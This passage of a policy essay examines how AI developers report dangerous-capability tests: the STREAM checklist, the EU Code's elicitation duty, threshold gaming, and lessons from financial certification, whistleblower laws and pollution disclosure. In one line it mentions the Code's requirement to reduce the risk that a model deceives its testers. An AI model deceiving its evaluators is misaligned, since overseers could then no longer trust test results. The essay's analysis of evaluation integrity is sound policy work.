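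The most developed format for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to one test.

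Of those 23, at least one of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked met 16 at least partly, and eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. The best any single test managed was:

- **OpenAI's o3:** 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least partly
- **Anthropic's Claude Opus 4:** 11 of 23
- **Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 5 of 19

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. Encouragingly, each company left out details that another had published without apparent harm, so commercial secrecy and security can't explain all the gaps. Besides the missing statement of what would have changed the conclusion, no report fully described elicitation, which a reader needs to detect a weak test.

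McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test. They supply a three-page template and model answers, which make honest reporting easier but also give a careless developer good sentences to copy. Some items are harder to answer with copied text. A developer asked how often two human graders agreed has to give a number that an auditor can check, while one asked to "describe quality control" can write almost anything.

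Turning the checklist into a total score would be a mistake. If a law required any 15 of the 23 items, a developer could skip the eight most awkward ones, much as companies picked projects for the greenhouse gas register. It would be better to make the important items compulsory and let a developer withhold a sensitive one only if an independent body has seen it.

A popular format may also discourage better ones. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that its own proposal carries this risk. It also notes that some relevant information exists only in the records of how a test was run, so a form based on published results will never capture it. Maintainers therefore need to revise a format regularly, although every revision makes older reports harder to compare with newer ones.

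### The European duty to test well

The European Code regulates the quality of the tests instead of setting a checklist. Signatories must make their tests scientifically rigorous, which the Code breaks down into internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result applies to the real world) and reproducibility. They must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, including by matching what realistic attackers could get out of the model, testing it with the tools it would have in ordinary use, and reducing the risk that it deceives its testers.

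The developer that gave its model no terminal and only one attempt at each practice break-in would struggle to defend that test under the Code, because real attackers have terminals. If the rule had instead required "a terminal and at least ten attempts", the developer could provide exactly that and comply, even after attackers had started running hundreds of attempts with better software.

Under the broader duty, somebody has to decide what counts as state of the art, usually after the fact. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed legal rules take more work to write than broad standards but less to apply, so they suit behaviour that occurs often and in similar forms. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and each model raises somewhat new questions, so a broad standard makes sense here, provided that the AI Office has enough experts to apply it.

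A regulator can set a precise minimum and also state that meeting it is no defence if a better test was plainly available. The Code already does something similar by combining the general duty to elicit a model's abilities with a requirement to attach at least five random samples from each relevant test.

### Making a limit harder to exploit

Using several tests makes it harder for a developer to stop just short of a threshold, but the result depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of three independent tests has a 30% chance of missing it. If one positive result is enough to trigger safeguards, the chance of missing the danger is under 3%. If all three must be positive, it is about 66%. However, if each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, triggering safeguards on any one positive result raises that chance to about 27%. A developer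 that can choose how to combine the tests after seeing the results has as much freedom as one that can choose the test.

Publishing the full range of results has a similar complication. In the earlier example of a hacking test run in five ways, a developer that reported only the lowest score had an 84% chance of appearing below the threshold. A regulator might count the highest score instead, but then the developer would have a reason to test only once. If the rule fixes all five set-ups in advance, requires the developer to report every score and judges the model by the middle one, the model appears below the threshold only about 17% of the time.

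Scores close to a limit deserve extra suspicion because they are uncertain. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If the limit is 50%, a rule could compare it with the unfavourable end of that margin, 52%, instead of the score itself. Developers would still have a cutoff to aim for, but they would have a reason to run larger tests, which have smaller margins. Safeguards that tighten in small steps would do more to reduce the incentive to score just inside a limit.

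A precise threshold doesn't help if it is set in the wrong place, and a developer that sets its own has an interest in setting it high. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance a non-binding, indicative set of results that would make them more worried. This leaves room for judgment, which they think is justified while the science is immature, but a developer that changed its mind would still have to explain why in public. An outside reviewer should see the proposed thresholds before testing starts and ask why the figure is 20 break-ins and not 10. The reviewer may not know the right number any better than the developer, but doesn't have a launch that depends on the answer.

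## Do penalties, signed statements and whistleblowers make reports more truthful?

Someone at a company usually knows that a test was weak or a number in the accounts is wrong well before an auditor or regulator does. Lawmakers have tried to get this information disclosed by making executives sign reports, protecting and paying employees who speak up, and reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. These measures have been used for much longer in finance and pollution control than in AI.

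### Executives who sign the accounts

In the summer of 2002, after Enron's collapse, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then made a similar duty permanent for all listed companies. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

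An executive who certifies a report only "to their knowledge" could avoid responsibility by taking care not to learn of problems. The SEC therefore also requires companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", which Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) describes as designed to ensure that companies file compliant documents. In practice, these routines carry information from staff to the executives who sign, and the executives must certify that they have evaluated them. Under another section of the Act, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

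Early studies of certification mostly measured how investors reacted. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that certification did not sway investors, according to Florida State University (2007). Haslem said this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". But *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs*, which covers 42 banking groups, reports that their shares rose by an average of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day they certified.

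Most of the banks' gain went to those that signed before the deadline. This fits the unravelling argument, because signing early was voluntary and a bank with doubtful accounts would probably have avoided it. Signing on the last day showed only that the bank had obeyed an order. Neither study measured whether the accounts became more accurate.

### Why companies admit weaknesses late

There is better evidence on a related duty in Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires companies to report any material weakness in their financial controls. Outsiders normally can't distinguish a company with sound controls from one that is hiding a weakness. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that later restated their accounts and clearly had weak controls when they made the original errors. They then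 examined the control reports that had accompanied the faulty accounts.

Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over the years. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money, were larger, or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed auditors or management, perhaps because new people have little reason to protect their predecessors' record.

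The 32.4% probably understates how often companies are candid. A company that reported a weakness early and fixed it may never have needed to restate its accounts, and so would not be in the sample. Some of the silent companies may also have missed a weakness that became obvious only once someone found the error. Rice and Weber tried to separate failures to detect a weakness from failures to disclose it, but acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies that never restate.

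A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu, summarized in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, suggests why so many companies wait. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. So 30% of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness did so before restating, which is close to the earlier figure.

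The companies that had given a warning were afterwards about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top executive within a year. These estimates account for the size and length of the misstatement and the fall in the share price. The pattern also held in cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting.

The researchers' explanation is that a company that has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about it. A company that kept quiet can say it discovered the weakness along with the error, and the researchers found no sign that such companies were punished more for having wrongly reported sound controls. An executive who suspects a weakness therefore has a good reason to wait, because the error may never come to light. The companies that gave warnings may have had worse problems in ways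 the data did not capture, but the result still does little to encourage candour.

### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, excluding those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for very little.

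No single group exposed most of the frauds. In a 2007 version of the paper by Dyck and colleagues, employees had exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, journalists and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards.

Employees came first on this list even though speaking up usually hurt them. In the October 2009 version of the paper by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became known had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that employees "seem to lose" by speaking up, unless they can share in money that the government recovers.

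That exception comes from the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government. An employee who knows that a hospital is overbilling a public insurance programme can sue on the government's behalf. The government investigates and may take over the case, and the employee receives between 15% and 30% of any money recovered. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often use this law. Dyck and colleagues found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were rarely possible. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the industries differ in other ways. For example, a billing clerk may see more of a hospital's fraud than an engineer sees of a manufacturer's.

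Whistleblowers also help after an investigation has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined government records of employees' allegations with all American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid higher penalties, guilty executives served longer sentences, and regulators opened proceedings sooner. Compliance Week reports that in an earlier draft, penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long. According to JD Supra, the draft covered 145 actions with a whistleblower, which took an average of ten months longer, apparently because regulators had more information to check.

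Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in the most serious cases, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the number and type of violations, but they could not randomly assign whistleblowers to cases.

### Paying for information

Companies often object that rewards will encourage employees to bring weak claims. They can point to *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), which found that only 30% of the False Claims Act suits in its sample ended in a settlement, and that only half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally. However, whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate. Going straight to the government was probably sensible in those cases.

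A low settlement rate also doesn't show what happens when rewards rise. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested this using appeals-court decisions that made whistleblowing more lucrative. The 2021 journal version of their study reports that employees then filed more suits and that investigations took longer. The share of suits that the government joined and the share that settled both rose, which suggests that the extra money didn't mainly attract hopeless claims. The government's decision to join is stronger evidence of merit than a settlement, since some defendants may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of a trial. Dyck and colleagues also found no increase in frivolous suits where rewards were available.

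Whistleblower rewards are usually smaller than the ones that make headlines. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000, which helps make up for lost income. A senior AI researcher who risked a career and a large holding of company shares would need far more.

Rewards for whistleblowers may help mostly by deterring managers from cheating. In 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC began paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee explain that it is hard to measure whether this deterred fraud, because the programme applied to nearly all listed companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. They used companies that already faced a similar threat under state law. Some states have false claims laws that employees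 can use when a fraud causes losses to a state pension fund that holds the company's shares. The SEC's programme changed less for these companies.

Berger and Lee used a score that estimates a company's risk of fraud from its published accounts. The score fell by up to 22% at companies that had not previously faced the state laws, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. In a related study, Lee estimated the effect of the state laws at 7% and that of the SEC's programme at about the same (Chicago Booth). Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion, based partly on accounting adjustments that a company's cash flow, revenue and property could not explain (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, 2018).

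These studies all infer honesty from patterns in the accounts, so their exact percentages don't deserve much weight. But several methods give results in the same direction, probably because each employee who might talk raises the chance of detection in the deterrence condition.

### Leniency for companies that confess

A company can also report its own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly (normally within 21 days) and fixes it. The company must come forward before the regulator or somebody else finds the problem, and it may still have to hand over any money it saved by breaking the rule.

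Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported their own violations. Those companies, which had also committed to policing themselves, went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average.

In a 2008 version, Toffel and Short compared facilities by compliance record and found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases among those with a clean record, but no such evidence among those with a history of problems. Relaxing checks on every company that confesses would therefore be a mistake for some of them. A company may also confess because new managers have already decided to clean up, in which case the leniency did not cause the improvement.

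Companies have used the EPA's self-disclosure policy more for breaches of reporting rules than for serious emissions. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* describes a 2022 evaluation in which the agency's inspector general found that the EPA's controls for verifying eligibility were inadequate. Such a policy could allow a new form of strategic compliance, in which a company confesses to a minor violation, receives less scrutiny and stays silent about a major one.

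### The incentive not to look

Harsher penalties for hiding bad results can lead a company to stop looking for them, because it can't conceal a result it never obtained.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to thoroughly test a model's hacking ability. There is a 20% chance of a bad result, which would require stronger safeguards and a delay, at a cost of $50 million. Whatever the result, the test is worth $4 million to the developer because it helps the engineers find faults. If the expected penalty for hiding a bad result is $5 million, the developer will run the test and hide the result if it is bad. The average cost of this plan is $1 million (20% of $5 million), which is less than the $4 million the test is worth.

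Lawmakers then raise the expected penalty to $60 million. Hiding a bad result would now cost more than the $50 million delay, so the developer would accept the delay, and the average cost of testing rises to $10 million. The developer therefore doesn't run the test. The public knows no more than it did before, and the engineers no longer learn the result.

The usual answer is a separate duty to test. In this example, an expected penalty of more than $6 million for skipping the test would make the developer run it, and the $60 million penalty would then make it report the result. A missing test is also much easier to notice than a hidden bad score. The developer could still run the test badly, so the duty also has to cover elicitation, as the European Code does.

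California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets no such minimum. It lets each large developer choose its tests, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to report.

The EPA's policy suggests how a duty to test can be combined with leniency. It offers no leniency for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, so a company can earn leniency only by checking more than it has to.

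Leniency on fines would help less with AI, because building a model with dangerous abilities isn't an offence under SB 53. Developers fear the cost of the delay and safeguards that follow a bad result, and a regulator can't waive those without defeating the purpose of the test. Leniency would be more useful for corrections. Suppose a developer realizes in March that it ran the hacking test in its January report without tools. Publishing a correction would give the state evidence that the first report was misleading, much as the companies that disclosed weaknesses gave evidence to the SEC. SB 53 doesn't expressly reduce the fine for a developer that comes forward, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

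The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a broader request from business groups, for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Such periods usually begin when the state notifies the company, so a developer could leave a misleading report in place until somebody complained, then correct it without a penalty. The EPA's version is better because it rewards only companies that report a violation before someone else does.

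### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their safety framework. Late in the process, legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith.

The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so it is narrower than its name suggests. The developer that reported 11 practice break-ins out of 40 had tested without tools. If its staff sincerely believed that tools made no difference, they acted in good faith. But a court could still find that belief unreasonable if other developers routinely supplied tools and got much higher scores.

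Whether a company can show good faith will often depend on what its staff wrote down. If an employee emailed that "this test tells us nothing without a terminal" and the report went out unchanged, the email would badly damage the company's defence. The company may respond by fixing the test, or it may teach its staff not to send such emails. The penalties that followed early warnings in finance suggest the second response is a real danger.

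*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. It argues that the safest course for a company is to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, because any statement about it might later turn out to be misleading. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but it is less of a problem for safety reports, because large developers are required to summarize their risk assessments.

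SB 53 doesn't require any executive to sign the safety report, which makes it harder to show who knew that a statement was misleading. The company pays the fines, so a manager who chose a weak test and collected a bonus for an early launch may lose nothing.

### Who may report an AI developer

California's *Labor Code section 1107* limits SB 53's special whistleblower protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A tester who ran a hacking evaluation would probably qualify. A salesperson who saw an email about it would have only the weaker general rights that California gives to employees who report illegal conduct.

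Late amendments to California's AI law removed whistleblower protections for contractors. According to the committee's analysis, this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who are hired to attack a company's own models. They are among the few outsiders who see how a developer tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticizes the narrower eligibility. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Legislators removed them from the original bill (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

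California's whistleblower protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. According to the text published by FindLaw, they may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation, so an employee who knows the developer skipped a promised test doesn't have to prove that anyone was in danger. An employee who thinks the framework is too weak does have to show such a danger.

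If the company retaliates, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to its decision to do so. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The section protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists, who exposed as many frauds as auditors did in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

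| | False Claims Act | SEC programme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with evidence of fraud against the government | Anyone with information about a securities violation | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Reward | 15% to 30% of the money recovered | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1m | None |
| Who can bring the case | The whistleblower or the government | The SEC and other agencies | For violations, the attorney general only; the employee can sue over retaliation |

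California could not copy the SEC's whistleblower rewards without changes. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so a case about a single misleading report would never exceed the SEC's $1 million minimum for paying a reward. Even without that minimum, a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, and the employee would have to wait for the state to win. A useful reward would need larger fines or money from another source.

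### The fine and the launch date

California legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. New York cut its fines in the same proportion, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to seek California's penalty.

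Whether a maximum fine of $1 million deters a developer depends heavily on the developer's size. Suppose a new model adds 2% to annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, launching a month early is worth about $17 million before costs, so the fine would offset less than two days of that gain. The original $10 million maximum would also have offset only part of it. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the same month is worth about $830,000, so a $1 million fine would be enough if it were certain. But if the chance of detection is only 10%, the expected fine is $100,000, which is too small to deter either company.

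The law ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation, so a developer that omits a release date can be fined less than one that hides a dangerous result. The business groups called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, which would be a fair complaint if the fine were automatic.

The state can increase the pressure by counting several violations or by using other laws, as it has in its suit against OpenAI. The European maximum fine rises with the company's turnover. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, the 3% maximum is $300 million, and a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $30 million, which exceeds the $17 million gain. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and at the same 10% chance, a fine below about $170 million would not be enough to deter the developer.

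## Can outsiders catch false reports, and does publication change what firms do?

A fine deters a company only if somebody notices the violation, and that person often has no official role, such as a neighbour with an air sampler, a researcher with a second set of data or a customer who tests the product. Publication gives these people a claim to check. It may also change a company's behaviour even when nobody checks, because managers dislike publishing bad numbers. Researchers have looked for both effects in the reports that American factories file on toxic chemicals.

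### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, Congress required manufacturers to tell the public every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released into the air, water and ground. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The plant fills in a standard form for each chemical, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

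In 1985, Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, which companies dismissed as "environmental paranoia". The companies' own first reports put the total at 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times as much, according to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*. Most of these releases were legal, which probably encouraged honest reporting, since a plant that disclosed them risked embarrassment but usually not a fine.

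Investors also seem to have learned from the inventory. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the figures. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures. But Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found no significant share-price reaction for oil refineries. Investors may already have known that refineries polluted heavily. Bui also thinks people have overstated the inventory's effect.

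Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to publication, because Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990 and changes at a few large plants can shift the national total. Graham and Miller cite three paper mills that accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was producing less because demand was weak, and one had installed new equipment under a settlement with the EPA.

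The choice of years also affects the reported trend. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) announced a 21% fall in releases between 2014 and 2023. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, reported that releases in the same data rose by about 10% between 2021 and 2023.

### Reductions that happened only on paper

The law lets plants choose among several methods of estimating their releases instead of measuring them. When the paper industry's trade association adopted new methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold, presumably with little change in actual emissions. A plant can also reclassify a process, calling it "on-site recycling" one year and "in-process recovery", which it doesn't have to report, the next. Graham and Miller cite a study that found that half of the waste reductions plants reported between 1991 and 1994 were paper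 changes of this kind.

The reporting thresholds can also create a false improvement. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases about 2,830. Its actual releases have fallen by less than 6%, but it no longer has to report, so its figure in the inventory drops from 3,000 to nothing. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds. When people sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, this could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. This could happen without any plant lying, and many may have cut their use of a chemical for ordinary reasons. Readers could have avoided the mistake if plants that dropped out had been required to say so.

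For its first decade, the inventory also left out the largest sources. The EPA added mines, electric utilities and several other industries in 1998. A year later, 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases, while about 20,700 manufacturing plants reported 2.3 billion.

The inventory measures releases in pounds, regardless of how toxic each chemical is. A company that wants to get off the list of top polluters therefore gains more by cutting 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent than 500 pounds of a potent carcinogen. Graham and Miller write that getting off the list was the overriding goal of many executives who responded to it, so these executives preferred quick fixes to changes in their products. An AI developer that had to publish only its number of safety incidents would have a similar reason to eliminate the trivial ones.

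### Comparing the reports with other evidence

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings. This is weaker evidence of false reporting than the backchecks in Gujarat, where engineers measured the same chimney twice, because an air monitor also picks up pollution from cars and from businesses too small to report.

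Marchi and Hamilton therefore also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. A quantity has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, and its first digit is 1 the whole way. To get from 9,000 to 10,000 it has to grow by only 11%. Numbers that range from tens to millions therefore start with 1 much more often than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

**P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)**

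Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in a dataset should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Testing reports for this difference makes sense only if the true quantities roughly follow the law, so Marchi and Hamilton tested chemicals for which the monitors' readings did. Reports on lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, failed the test.

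A failed digit test can't identify a dishonest plant, and rough estimates or rounding could also cause the failure. The problem may also have been temporary. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied Benford's law to lead emissions reports and found signs that they had become more accurate. The method would be of little use for AI evaluations because most of their scores are percentages, which don't range widely enough.

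Aerial measurements have exposed a much larger gap for methane, the main component of natural gas. In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined about a million measurements of American oil and gas sites and estimated that six regions were losing almost 3% of the gas they produced, roughly three times the figure implied by the government's inventory. Official estimates rely heavily on multiplying equipment counts by average leak rates, which works badly when a few sites leak enormously. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced over half of the well-site emissions. So the official figure could be far too low even if every company had followed the method honestly. A small set of AI safety tests can similarly miss rare but severe failures.

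Outsiders can sometimes take measurements without anyone's permission. In August 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, sampled the air at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas, for ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The five-day averages were between 50 and 172 parts per trillion. The EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. At one site, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Aerodyne Research also ran three instruments that used different techniques and gave similar results, so faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation. Five days is too short a period to estimate lifetime exposure well. The samples give residents a reason to ask which plant released the gas and whether its reports were wrong, but they aren't enough on their own to determine either.

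Independent measurements are more valuable when official ones can disappear. Communities have for decades used the EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution against polluters, but this year the estimates are missing (Mulkey 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*).

### Does publication change conduct?

The cleanest evidence comes from American mines. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, listed companies that own mines have had to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports, and to file a separate notice whenever inspectors issue an "imminent danger order" for a serious breach. The mine safety regulator already published all of this on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) therefore measures the effect of putting the same information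 where investors would see it, by comparing mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not.

The first group had about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries as a result, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Some of the drop in injuries could be under-reporting, since mines report their own injuries, but inspectors write the citations. Productivity also fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the mines changed how they operated. Investors reacted more strongly when a company filed a notice than when the information appeared only on the regulator's website. The typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse, and mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much.

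Water companies face no such pressure from investors, because many are public bodies and nearly all are local monopolies. Since 1999, each has had to give its customers a yearly report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the duty to mail reports reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. In a separate commentary, Bennear and Olmstead suggest that the utilities reduced violations because they feared a political reaction. The reports themselves were unlikely to have taught the utilities anything, they thought, since utilities already had to tell the state about violations.

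The two researchers later reached a different view with a colleague in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). Using national data, they found about a third fewer violations after the reports began, a drop that lasted at least four years. But mailing the reports added little that they could measure reliably, and customers' income and politics made no difference. They think the most likely explanation is that compiling the reports led utilities to improve their processes. Because all the utilities had to start reporting at about the same time, other changes in those years may explain part of the drop.

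Some of the improvement may also reflect changes in reporting rather than cleaner water. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Baker and colleagues mention earlier evidence that utilities chose their samples strategically. The main bacteria rule allowed up to 5% of a larger system's samples to test positive each month, so a utility with three positives out of 40 (7.5%) could take another 20 clean samples and reach exactly 5%, with every result accurate. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 systems.

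Sorabh Tomar found in 2023 that American industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% after the government began to publish each facility's figures. Measuring emissions without publishing them had no such effect. Publication apparently led managers to compare their plants with others, partly because they worried about future legislation.

There is also some evidence on rules that, like the AI laws, make a firm write its own plan. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, without setting any limits. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, studied data on about 31,000 plants and report that releases fell more at those subject to these rules. The plants reported their own releases, so this result has the same weaknesses as the inventory.

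### Readers who can do something

David Weil, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and Elena Fagotto argued in 2006 that disclosure works when readers can use the information in decisions they already make and the firm cares enough about those decisions to change its behaviour. The mining results fit this argument well. Fund managers read financial reports every day and can sell shares within minutes, but few would ever have visited the mine regulator's website.

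Someone often has to make published data easy to understand before it changes what firms do. In 1998, the group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website built on pollution data that had been public for nine years. It cost about $450,000 to set up. Visitors could enter a postcode, see the polluters nearby and send them a ready-made fax. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to start cutting pollution further.

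Many people are interested in AI safety reports, but few of them have much power over the developer. A person choosing a chatbot has little reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a virus, because almost all of that risk falls on other people. A bank cares more about security and reliability, so it may read the results on jailbreaks and skip those on biology. California's attorney general can seek a fine for a misleading report, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a launch, even if an honest report is alarming. The EU's AI Office can demand changes or a recall, which probably makes it the most important reader.

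Rival developers and prospective employees may matter more than the public because they understand the reports. If one company publishes its full elicitation methods and another doesn't, the second company's own researchers will notice, much as plant managers compared their plants' emissions. This only works if the reports are comparable.

### Three fallacies about transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against expecting much from publication. It examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, and identifies three fallacies, each described as a gap.

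The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013 requires a summary that states, for example, whether the training data include copyrighted or personal material. It doesn't require a developer to tell an author whether it used her book, even if that is what she wants to know.

The *enforcement gap* is the gap between a legal duty to disclose and the means to make companies disclose truthfully. Shen and colleagues point to food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it later stopped random sampling, and obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books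 also risks a lawsuit that could cost far more than the small fines under California's Unfair Competition Law, so staying vague may be cheaper.

Accurate disclosures can fail to improve what firms do, a problem called the *impact gap*. When US law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much sesame is less risky for a company than declaring too little. Similarly, if every good model was trained on the same scraped web pages, customers who object to that have no good alternative.

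Some of these criticisms apply to safety reports more than others. The specification gap is wide, because readers can't judge the danger from a summary of test results that omits the set-up. Enforcement is somewhat better, since SB 53 at least names an enforcer and sets larger fines. The biggest difference is that outsiders can test a released model's behavior themselves, whereas they can rarely work out from its answers what was in its training data.

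### Testing a released model again

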